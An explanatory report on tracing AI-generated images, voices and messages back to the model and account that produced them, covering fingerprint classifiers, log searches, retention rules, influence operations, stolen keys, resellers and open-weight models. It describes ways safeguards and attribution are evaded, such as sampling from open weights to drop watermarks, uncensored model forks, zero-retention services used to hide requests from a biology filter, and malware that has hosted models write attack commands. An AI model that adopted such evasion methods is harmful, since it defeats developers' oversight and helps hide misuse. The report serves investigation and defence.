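A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 256 squares. When Livne and colleagues ran a test with 25 generators, one square was enough to identify the right generator 91.9% of the time. Using 16 squares raised this to 98.2%, and using all 256 raised it to 98.9%. The best earlier method they compared reached 62.0%.

The network looks at texture rather than what the picture shows. Livne and colleagues found good evidence for this by adding the fine texture from one generator's images to real photographs and to plain gray images. As they made the texture stronger, the network increasingly attributed the result to that generator. This also suggests that someone could frame a company by adding its generator's texture to someone else's picture. Livne and colleagues didn't test RPA against people trying to fool it, which they describe as an important open problem.

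Accuracy was 95.0% on a second set of images, called OpenFake, from 27 generators. Livne and colleagues describe these images as collected in the wild, which would make this figure more relevant to an investigation. But *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), by the team that made OpenFake, describes about one million synthetic images that text-to-image systems generated to pair with real ones. OpenFake varies more in image size and prompts than the first set, but the 95.0% may mostly reflect files that had never passed through a social network.

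In about 85% of its errors in both tests, RPA mistook one model for a close relative, such as another modified version of the same downloadable model. Its accuracy is therefore higher than these figures if an investigator only needs to know the model's family.

### Image generators missing from the list

Livne and colleagues trained RPA on images from 17 of the 27 generators and tested whether it rejected images from the other ten, then repeated this with four more random selections. They set the threshold so that RPA accepted 95% of images from the generators it was trained on. The share of images from the other generators that it correctly rejected varied widely.

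| Generator RPA had not learned | Images it rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Google's Imagen 4 | 99% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| SDXL, a downloadable model | 41% |
| Juggernaut, a fine-tuned version of SDXL | 18% |
| xAI's Grok 2 | 13% |
| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often to give it a particular style. The new model's images keep much of the original's texture, so RPA tends to attribute them to a related model on the list. An investigator might then identify the right model family but the wrong model.

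The last rows of the table are more worrying. Midjourney 6 is at least related to Midjourney 7, which RPA had learned. DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 aren't fine-tuned versions of any other generator on the list, yet RPA confidently attributed most of their images to one of those generators. If someone had made Elena's portrait with DALL·E 3 and the investigator's program didn't include that generator, the program would almost certainly attribute the portrait to another one. The figures for some generators come from only one or two of the five selections, so they could change with another list.

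Adding the missing generator helps. Livne and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which took about two minutes. RPA then identified the ten new generators 85.1% of the time, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. With just ten example images from each of nine generators in another dataset, it reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing.

*Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a small database of images from every generator and looking up the closest match to a new picture. Adding a generator takes only a few stored examples. An investigator can also look at the matching images, which are easier to question than a bare percentage. But somebody still has to notice that a new generator exists and collect pictures from it.

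A developer may not need to tell all its rivals apart. OpenAI could check only whether its own model made Elena's portrait, and it can generate as many examples of its own images as it wants. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, studied this question with DALL·E 3. A simple classifier worked well on the generators it was trained on but did poorly on newer ones. They improved it by also training it on unlabeled images from the internet, all treated as not from DALL·E 3. Because a few might be DALL·E 3 images, they limited how much worse the classifier could get on images whose source they knew.

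### What happens after someone posts or forwards an image

Elena's portrait probably won't reach the developer in its original form.

| | Typical laboratory test | Elena's portrait |
|---|---|---|
| File | Straight from the generator | A screenshot from a dating site |
| Compression | None, or one known step | Several unknown steps |
| Editing | None, or one known change | Perhaps cropped, filtered or retouched |
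| Possible sources | A fixed list | Any generator, or a stolen photograph |

Livne and colleagues trained a version of RPA on compressed, blurred and resized images so that it would handle damaged images better. It was still 98.0% accurate on clean images, and its accuracy fell only gradually as they damaged the images, with heavy blur reducing it most. The training also made the network rely less on fine detail. When they removed the finest half of the detail, the ordinary version's accuracy fell to 13.8%, while the new version still reached 83.3%. But they never combined different kinds of damage in training. A dating site may both shrink and compress a portrait, and Martin may then crop the screenshot.

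Other methods respond very differently to the same damage. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of methods on images from 31 generators, 14 of them commercial. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Clean images | Half size | Moderate JPEG compression | Heavy JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
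| HiFi-Net | 96.8% | 88.9% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 77.3% | 60.3% |
| RepMix | 90.0% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 81.0% |
| Omni-DFA | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 83.8% |

HiFi-Net and Omni-DFA do equally well on clean images, but only Omni-DFA would be much use on a picture from a website. RepMix was less accurate than HiFi-Net on clean images but more than five times as accurate after moderate compression. RepMix did badly on blurred images, though, so a method that withstands one kind of damage may not withstand another.

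An image's subject can also mislead a classifier. Mou and colleagues trained the methods on images of a single subject, such as cats, human faces or bedrooms, and tested them on other subjects. The best method's average accuracy was only about 71%, even on clean images. A classifier trained mainly on portraits might do well with Elena's face and much worse with the fake trading site's advertisements.

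Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, tested images that had passed through three real social platforms. Their method, SpCon, uses the generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. SpCon runs the picture through twice and compares how much each pass changes the coarse and fine detail. Pictures from that generator tend to change in a characteristic way.

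The results depended on how many example images SpCon had from other sources. With none, it scored a picture from the right generator above one from elsewhere 86% of the time. With examples from the rival generators in the test, this rose to 97%. These results are encouraging for images that have spread online, but the test covered only seven open models. SpCon also needs access to the generator's autoencoder, so a company could use it to check for its own generator's images if the autoencoder is suitable, but an outsider couldn't if the autoencoder is secret.

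The 86% also makes SpCon look more reliable than it would be in practice. Its average precision in that setting was 0.55, meaning that, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, only slightly more than half of the images it flagged came from the right generator.

### Fakes that really circulated, and video

Most tests on fakes collected from social media check only whether AI made them, not which model did. OpenFake tested its detector on a hand-checked set of 163 deepfakes and 1,057 real images. The detector correctly passed 99.2% of the real images but caught only 127 of the deepfakes (77.9%). An investigator who used it to decide which images to trace would miss the other 36.

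*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), a detection company's test of its own product, found a similar pattern. The product missed more AI-generated images among those circulating on Reddit than in OpenFake's main collection, but false alarms on real images stayed low. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate its product's weaknesses, so this finding is more convincing than a high overall score would be.

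Video is even harder. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all struggled, and simple changes to a file could fool them, especially with video. These results are about detection, so they don't show how often a program could identify the model that made a video.

RPA's accuracy on still images is a poor guide to its accuracy on video, because videos are usually heavily compressed when shared, which can remove fine texture. A fake video may also combine a face from one model with a voice from another. An investigator can test the soundtrack and individual frames separately, but tracing the voice wouldn't identify who made the face software. If Elena's operator had hired a real person for a video call and changed only her face, most of the picture would come from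 an ordinary camera.

### How much proof each decision needs

A developer doesn't need much proof to open an inquiry, because the next step is usually to check its own records. If a program raises the estimated chance that the developer's model made the portrait from 10% to 40%, that is a good reason to look. A low score shouldn't rule out an inquiry if the file is a poor copy, as the 2% result for the Biden call shows. But searching logs exposes other customers' material to staff, so a weak match is a better reason to search for one picture or phrase than to look through everyone's accounts.

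Identifying the model doesn't identify the user, so banning an account takes different evidence. The developer needs to find the picture, or the script of the voice message, in an account's history. It also needs some sign that the user took part in the deception, because the user might have generated Elena's portrait for a novel and posted it online, where the scammer found it.

A public accusation needs the most proof, because a mistake can harm a company that had no part in the crime. Firc and colleagues' tests show how hard it is to reach that level of proof from sound alone. They set one program to wrongly match only 0.1% of clips from other systems. It then found about 22% of the true matches on the kind of data it had learned from, but only about 1.25% on a new dataset.

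Suppose a newspaper uses that program on 1,000 clips, 100 of which came from the company it suspects. On familiar data, the program would flag about 22 of the company's clips and one of the other 900, so about 96% of the matches would be right. On the new data, it would flag roughly one clip from each group, and only about 58% of the matches would be right. The false-match rate is 0.1% in both cases, so a newspaper that reported only that figure would make a match on the new data seem much more reliable than it is.

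Before naming a company, an investigator should try to get the original file and use at least two methods that don't share a classifier. The tests should include close relatives of the suspected model, and clips or images that have gone through the same compression as the file. The investigator should also give the company a chance to check its logs, though if it finds nothing, it may just have deleted the record.

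Pindrop had less evidence than this for its public claim about the Biden call. It acknowledged in its article that another system with similar components might have been used, but claimed in the headline to have revealed the engine. The reported account suspension suggests that Pindrop was right. But with only the phone recording and the two scores, a careful journalist could have reported that the tests pointed to ElevenLabs, and would have needed ElevenLabs's records to say more.

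## Getting from the model to the account, and from the account to the harm

A watermark or fingerprint that points to a developer's model can give the developer a reason to search its records, but thousands of customers may use that model. To find Elena's operator, the developer has to match something Martin received with something an account produced. The account's history may then lead to other victims. Both searches depend on what records the developer has kept, and either can lead to the wrong person.

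### Searching the logs

The simplest search looks for an exact string of characters, such as the address of the fake trading site. A full sentence can also work if it is unusual. A sentence about the boat Martin built with his late wife might bring up one conversation, while "Good morning, how did you sleep?" would bring up a huge number of innocent ones.

An exact search for a sentence fails if the operator changed a single word. To allow for edits, software can split two texts into short overlapping runs of words and count how many they share. If the chatbot wrote "You make me laugh even when the whole day has gone wrong" and the operator changed "whole" to "entire", seven of the sentence's ten three-word runs would stay the same. An unrelated sentence would usually share none.

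Small edits like this occur in real cases. OpenAI banned accounts behind a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. One published article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but someone had removed the em-dashes, apparently to hide the use of AI. In a separate operation, an article on a Ghanaian news site had also lost its em-dashes, which garbled the text. Removing em-dashes would do little to hide either article from a search for near matches.

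If a text has been rewritten more heavily, the developer has to search by meaning. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this as a way to detect AI writing in their 2023 paper *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The company running a model would store everything the model generated, then look for the stored text closest in meaning to a suspicious one. With 15 million stored texts, the method recognized 80% to 97% of the generated texts that another model had paraphrased, and it wrongly matched about 1% of human-written texts.

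That was a small collection by today's standards. The dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated produced 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and at that rate it would have produced 15 million in about three months. In a much larger set of logs, more unrelated texts will resemble any given message by chance. But staff can check a match by reading the conversation, which they can't do with a classifier's percentage.

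The developer can compare hashes for Elena's portrait. The kind used in Content Credentials changes if anyone alters the file at all, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does. One simple version shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine gray squares and records whether each square is brighter than the next one in its row, which gives 64 ones and zeros. If the portrait in the logs and Martin's screenshot differ in only five of the 64 places, they are probably the same picture, since two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. Cropping can defeat this version because it shifts the grid. Many portraits also have similar patterns of light and dark, so a person should still compare the two.

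Dates narrow all these searches, because the chatbot must have produced a message before the operator sent it. They also help show whether text went from the chatbot to the web or from the web to the chatbot. In the Rudnev campaign, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on October 26, and it appeared under a journalist's name on October 27. If the user had pasted it into ChatGPT on October 28, they might just have been a reader who found it online.

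### How long the records last

None of these searches works once the developer has deleted the material. The table lists the main retention periods from OpenAI's API documentation and from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, *Covered Models* and *How long do you store my data?*.

| Service | Usual period for prompts and outputs | What the company may keep longer | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
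| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Material it must keep by law or needs to prevent harm | With OpenAI's approval |
| Claude consumer apps | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Flagged chats, up to 2 years | Not available |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Flagged material, up to 2 years | By agreement |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2 | At least 30 days | Material in a safety investigation or that the law requires it to keep | Only if Anthropic authorizes it |

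For most Claude models, an investigator can't count on conversations being kept for even 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises API customers deletion within 30 days, while its developer documentation describes conversations as not retained by default. Both can be true if deletion often happens sooner than 30 days.

Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven, if its classifiers flag the chats as violating its rules. These longer periods would probably not help Martin, because Elena's messages look harmless and the classifiers might never flag them.

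Businesses have good reasons to want early deletion. OpenAI points out that its customers handle health data, financial records and unpublished research, and that requiring an AI company to keep such material can conflict with those customers' duties to the people they serve. Logs also contain information about people who never chose to use the service, including Martin, whose messages the operator pasted in.

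This material can be very sensitive. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude. The requests included surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and working login details for several major Chinese companies. The customers thought they were using Kimi, so they had no reason to expect that a US company could read the requests.

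Some misuse, like the dating apps' deception, is visible only across many requests. That is the argument for keeping logs, and Anthropic's stated reason for the 30-day rule on its strongest models. Some customers objected to the rule. Anthropic still requires 30 days of retention by default, including for Fable 5.2, which it released in November. But eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications until a system that can keep the monitoring data on customers' own cloud storage is ready for them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the company as backing away from the rule, but the change is narrower than that headline suggests.

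OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also leaves the text under the customer's control, so a developer with Martin's screenshots would have to ask its customer to search for the text in them. A reputable company might agree, but a front company for the scam wouldn't. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate severe risks, but it first notifies the customer in writing, which could warn a dishonest one.

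Some people already use zero retention to hide their requests from AI developers. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. The company found that such requests normally went through a platform for life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and that the platform used a zero-retention service to hide what the requests contained. The platform's developers had also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, and investigators probably learned much of what they know from that use. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator regained access within days.

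### Posts that matched an account's output

When the records exist, a match can be very convincing. OpenAI used the name "Fish Food" for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

One match on a short political tweet might be a coincidence, but six matches from the same batch of seven are very hard to explain that way. The accounts also couldn't have copied one another, because each posted a different text. OpenAI found the same pattern on Telegram, where four channels posted comments from one batch. Another time, the user gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers had linked to Rybar, and asked for comments about it. Three channels then posted three of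 the comments, each with a link to the article.

These matches connect the text to a ChatGPT account, but they don't show who controlled the accounts on X. None of those accounts declared a link to Rybar, and some also posted material that OpenAI's models don't appear to have written. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to X. The user might have run the X accounts, or given the tweets to colleagues or a client.

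The logs also couldn't have shown how many people would see each tweet. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI, which makes sense because all the tweets came from the same prompt.

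Anthropic found an even more direct match with Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account was identical to text Claude had generated. The publisher was clear because the outlet had posted the text under its own name.

In the same investigation, Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had used Claude to write Russian-language news. One of the resulting Telegram posts got about 2,000 views. RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet, published slightly different versions of the headline, which an exact search would have missed. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output had involved Claude.

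In the Rybar and Sputnik cases, the companies described finding posts that matched text from accounts they were investigating. Someone who began with a post could make the same comparison in reverse, as long as the developer still had the logs.

### About 70 news sites and one deployment

Investigators can also connect artifacts to each other before they find the account. On September 11, 2025, several apparently independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. The articles appeared within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. Anthropic treated this as a sign of coordination.

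The timing alone would be fairly weak evidence, because honest news sites often publish the same agency story within minutes of each other. The hosting was stronger evidence. The operator had given the sites different names, political positions and invented reporters, but about 70 of them ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, meaning one published installation of website software. Their common deployment identifier let Anthropic tie the whole network to one account.

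Other details fit this explanation. Someone registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. More than 250 fake X accounts commented on the articles, and most of these accounts were created in June and July of that year. The prompts all specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. A pattern like that can help an investigator find related requests in the logs even when the articles share no sentences.

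Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. It found at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and their political slant changed with the client. It couldn't confirm which clients had commissioned the articles about Congo, and it found no evidence that a government had directed them. The logs and hosting records led to the agency but didn't include the contracts and payments that might identify its clients.

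### Following an account outward

A developer that has found an account still needs to find out what happened to the account's output. In one of Anthropic's cases, a person in rural Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce invented news in Bengali that supported the Awami League, a party then out of power. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches.

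The logs left little doubt about the purpose, since the operator had written that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found related videos on several channels and profiles across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but it couldn't identify the channels that had published the entire output.

The operator probably made this harder by turning the text into audio and video. An ordinary web search for a sentence would find nothing unless someone had transcribed the video. A livestream may also disappear when it ends, and Elena's private messages would be even harder to find.

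Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that people running influence campaigns had used Google's AI to help write articles and create other material, but it had not found any of this material in circulation. Some of it may never have left the users' computers. But Google noted that actors from several countries were making content for printed posters, and a search of social media would miss those unless someone posted a photograph.

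OpenAI also couldn't determine whether anyone had sent or replied to emails that accounts probably run from China were used to draft. The emails, addressed to US state officials and policy analysts, offered paid consulting work in the name of a supposed Hong Kong firm. OpenAI thought the aim might be to recruit sources.

A developer can sometimes use an account to find a campaign that its model didn't write. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI then found on X, on the art site Pixiv and on Blogspot. The posts don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models, so a search for ChatGPT's output would have missed them.

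### The Breakout Scale

Companies that trace influence content often grade its spread on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. Category One, the lowest, is for content that stays within one community on one platform. Category Two covers content that either reaches several communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its original community. Category Three content reaches several communities on several platforms. Category Four requires mainstream media coverage, and Category Five requires amplification by celebrities or other prominent people. Category Six is for content that leads to a policy response or that calls for violence.

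Anthropic and OpenAI gave these grades to operations they had investigated.

| Operation | What the company found | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets in Kenya | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| About 70 fake news sites | Appeared on the network's own sites and X accounts, with little engagement | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Related videos on several channels across three platforms | Three |
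| "Fish Food" | Spread widely on X and Telegram, but not to mainstream news | Top of Three |
| Campaign defending Rudnev | Most Facebook posts got single-digit engagement, but Argentinian news sites ran some articles | Low end of Four |
| Russian-run content in the Central African Republic | A radio station broadcast it daily | Four |

The scale measures where content traveled, not how many people saw or believed it, so the Rudnev campaign ranks above "Fish Food" even though one "Fish Food" tweet had more than 150,000 views. An article on a small regional news site can raise a campaign's grade while reaching fewer people than a popular tweet.

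Investigators also have to decide what counts as reaching a new community. Anthropic put a Malaysian operation in Category Two because its content was on several platforms but hadn't broken out into authentic communities. It put the Bangladeshi one in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the content had spread beyond the channels and accounts that posted it. The Bangladeshi channels may have had separate audiences, but on the published evidence the two cases look similar enough that another investigator might have graded them the same.

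View counts can mislead too. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and let its users set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The scale also isn't designed for fraud. Elena's conversation with Martin cost him $40,000, but it would rank at the bottom because it never left one private chat.

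### Why the account holder may not be the offender

A match in the logs identifies an account, but the account may belong to another victim. Anthropic described a French-speaking hacktivist who scanned publicly available software packages for API keys that companies had left exposed. The hacktivist rotated among the stolen keys so the attacks would blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Over a month, using only stolen keys, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 organizations, including targets in European politics.

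In another case, a criminal spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with a key stolen from one company. The logs would have shown that company's name and billing details beside the attacks. Banning the account would cut off the victim's service, and police who relied on the record might question the wrong people. A sudden change in language, working hours, network address or type of task can suggest that someone else has the key. The developer can then disable the key and contact its owner.

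Resellers obscure which model someone used as well as who they are. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic login details. A scammer who used that service could sincerely but wrongly tell police that Claude wrote his messages. Moonshot's customers would have thought they were using another model when Claude was answering them. In one ten-day period, the company relayed almost 300,000 of their requests to Anthropic through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If one of those customers had been running a romance scam, a fingerprint test might have correctly identified Claude, but the matching account would have belonged to the relay rather than the scammer.

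An investigator can sometimes recognize a relay from its technical records. The account that Anthropic found serving more than a dozen unrelated customers had a randomly generated email address, and its operator had logged in through proxies also used by a group of accounts the company had already banned. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that AI companies look for network data associated with services that pool accounts. One China-linked group used such a service to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so each developer might see only part of the group's activity.

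One person can also have many accounts. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29, so the operation could look small to someone who searched only one of them. Repeated details, such as the program's name and the fixed batches of headlines and stories, can help link accounts like these. But linked accounts aren't always equally involved. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was developing software for attack drones, and found that eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

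If the operator used another company's product, such as the "dating coach" app, the account belongs to that company, so the developer has to ask it which user wrote as Elena.

A user's conversations can reveal more about them than their registration details. Three Iranian propaganda operations reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but the operators repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs in their conversations. In the Indonesian dating scam, OpenAI found that a user asking for tax advice had given their occupation as "scammer".

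## When the model's weights are public

Suppose Elena's operator downloads an open-weight language model for the messages and an image model for the portrait, and runs both on a computer in the scam compound instead of opening a chatbot account. Martin receives the same messages and loses the same $40,000, but the models' developers can do much less about it.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded model on the operator's computer |
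|---|---|---|
| Check a victim's report | The developer compares it with its records | The developer has no records of this use |
| Read a watermark | Possible if the service adds one | The operator can usually leave it out |
| Compare fingerprints | May identify the model | May identify the model's family |
| Search the logs | Possible until the developer deletes them | Only on the operator's computer, if he kept any |
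| Stop the user | Close the account | There is no account |
| Fix the weakness | Change the service for everyone | Publish a new version, which leaves old copies as they were |

When Microsoft closed the loophole behind the Taylor Swift images, the change reached everyone who used Designer. But nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

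The watermark is easy to avoid because it often isn't in the weights. SynthID-Text adds it in the software that picks each word, after the model has calculated the probabilities. Someone who has the weights can instead use ordinary software that picks each word at random using those probabilities, and the text will have no watermark.

A developer that publishes weights should still search its logs, because it may also run the same model as a service. Moonshot, for example, offers Kimi through its own apps and API as well as for download. If the search finds nothing, whoever misused the model may have used a private copy or another company's server.

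### Models with many descendants

Many people who download a model don't use the original. They fine-tune it, or use a version that someone else has fine-tuned. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If one layer of the model is a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the adapter might consist of a grid B with 16 columns and a grid A with 16 rows:

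New layer = W + (B × A)

The original grid has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An adapter therefore takes little compute to train and is small enough to share easily. It can enable an image model to generate one person's face, but a fingerprint test of the adapted model may still identify it as the original or one of the original's other descendants.

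People also merge models by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.60 in the other, an equal merge sets it to 0.40. When someone makes a picture with the merged model, there may be no single original model for an investigator to trace it to.

Livne and colleagues estimate that a few dozen to a few hundred base models underlie image generation, and that sharing sites already host hundreds of thousands of distinct versions. If 300 base models had 300,000 descendants between them, identifying the right base model would still leave about 1,000 candidates on average.

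Livne and colleagues tested their image classifier on pictures from ten generators it hadn't learned to recognize, without specifying how many there were. The classifier sorted the pictures into seven groups, combining generators only when they belonged to the same family.

A user who runs a model privately also controls settings such as the number of steps the model takes to produce a picture. Livne and colleagues don't know how much of a fingerprint comes from these settings rather than from the weights. If much of it comes from the settings, the user could weaken the fingerprint by changing them, perhaps without meaning to.

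Knowing the model family can still save time. If Elena's portrait came from the Flux family of image models, an investigator could search sharing sites for Flux adapters. If the portrait shows a real woman, someone may have published an adapter trained on her face, and the site may have a record of who uploaded it. That record could lead to the adapter's maker, who may have nothing to do with the scam.

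### Download counts, model pages and seized computers

Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face publish download counts, which give a rough idea of a model's popularity. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used these counts to compare Kimi K2 Thinking with other open models. A month after its release, people had downloaded it only 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same point after its release, and less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

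Download counts don't measure use, let alone misuse. One download can serve thousands of people, and an automated system can download the same file every day. People can also inflate the counts. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a Hugging Face page that impersonated an OpenAI privacy filter and installed data-stealing software. The page reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and the attackers probably inflated both figures to make it look trustworthy.

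A model's name isn't reliable either. Six more pages carried similar malicious code, including one that advertised an "uncensored" version of Gemma and another that advertised a Qwen model trained on Claude's reasoning. An investigator counting model pages by name would have included both as evidence of demand for such models, although their purpose was to infect the people who wanted them.

A seized computer can provide much better evidence. If police find a model file on the operator's disk, they can compare its hash with that of the published file. A match identifies the exact version, which no test of Elena's writing could do. The chat program may also have saved the conversations. But police have to find the operator first, and a merged or converted copy of the model will have a different hash.

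### Malware that called a hosted Qwen model

Some people who misuse open models still rely on someone else's servers. In a November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, had used against Ukraine. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls it LAMEHUG. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

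The attackers disguised PROMPTSTEAL as an image generator. The malware reached victims as an email attachment, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. *From Prompt to Payload*, an analysis by the security software company Splunk, reports that one version also opened a decoy PDF aimed at a government body.

While the victim typed prompts for pictures, the malware sent its own prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One prompt was for Windows commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy Office and PDF files from the user's folders. The malware ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers' server.

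A model with 32 billion parameters takes up tens of gigabytes, far too much to hide in an email attachment, so the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API. Hugging Face can pass requests to other hosting companies, and Google doesn't say which company's servers ran the model. Alibaba made the model but probably had no record of the requests, so a Ukrainian investigator would have needed to start with Hugging Face.

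The logs might have been more useful for finding victims than for finding APT28. The requests came from infected computers, so the network addresses would have been the victims'. The prompts were also fixed, so a hosting service that had kept them could have searched for their exact wording and listed the machines that sent them.

It isn't clear what account information the host would have had. Google thinks the malware probably used stolen API tokens, in which case the account holders were victims too. Intezer, another security company, notes in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* that Splunk reported no credentials embedded in the malware. Splunk may have examined a different sample or left the tokens out of its description. Intezer also lists services that let people use hosted models without an account, so a host doesn't always have a customer record.

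Google had a much simpler task with PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware described in the same report. The malware contained a Gemini API key and used the model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize it. Google made the model and ran the service, so it could disable the associated assets and strengthen Gemini against similar requests. Alibaba could train a later version of Qwen to refuse such requests, but this wouldn't change the copies that hosts were already running.

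### The Malian platform that kept running

According to Anthropic, a subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic says the platform monitored all three of the country's mobile operators.

A model on the system's own computers wrote intelligence dossiers on the people under surveillance. An official could request a dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the system that wrote the dossiers. The system could also recognize people by voice after they changed SIM cards, flag people who used encryption or VPNs, and infer secret meetings.

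Lakana 360 didn't need Claude to run, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Anthropic could see from its records what the consultant had asked for, but not how many dossiers the intelligence service later produced or who they were about. Those details could matter a great deal, because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists.

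Anthropic doesn't name the local models. They were probably open-weight models, in which case their developers may have had no sign that an intelligence service was using them. Anthropic knew about the system only because the consultant used a hosted model to build it.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, according to Constantin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Someone who built a similar platform using only K3.1 Pro on their own hardware would leave no prompts for any AI company to find.

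### Deepfake models and criminal chatbots

Researchers can use model-sharing sites to study abuse that leaves no logs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) analyzed public information attached to models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images. It identified almost 35,000 model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women.

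Many of the pages contained signs that the models could make sexual images or were meant to. The number of variants rose sharply in August 2024, when the first Flux models came out. Flux produced better pictures than earlier open models and took few resources to adapt with LoRA. Making an adapter could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes. On Civitai, 80% of the "Celebrity" models had a LoRA tag.

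The study counted models, and a downloaded adapter might produce no abusive images or thousands. The count also leaves out adapters that people kept private or traded in closed groups, which may include many of those made to harass a classmate or former partner. It is therefore good evidence that the tools were easy to get, but it can't show how many images were made or how many people were harmed.

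*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studied uncensored language models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The researchers mapped which models on Hugging Face were built from which others, and what data their makers had used. Starting from a small set of known examples, they used this map to find more than 11,000 uncensored models. One had over 19 million downloads, although that doesn't mean 19 million people used it.

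Researchers looking for criminal use searched three underground forums for 1,124 keywords taken from the models' names. They collected 16,106 candidate listings, narrowed these down with another set of keywords and checked the remainder by hand. The search could miss a seller who gave a chatbot a new name and never mentioned the model behind it.

One forum user had posted a script for building a private chatbot called DarkGPT, with instructions for running it on any of several uncensored models. Two of these, Guanaco and Wizard-Vicuna, are based on Meta's Llama. A third is a version of Microsoft's Phi-2, and a fourth is based on SOLAR, which the South Korean company Upstage built from a model by the French company Mistral. If a suspect told police that DarkGPT wrote Elena's messages, the police still wouldn't know which company's model was involved.

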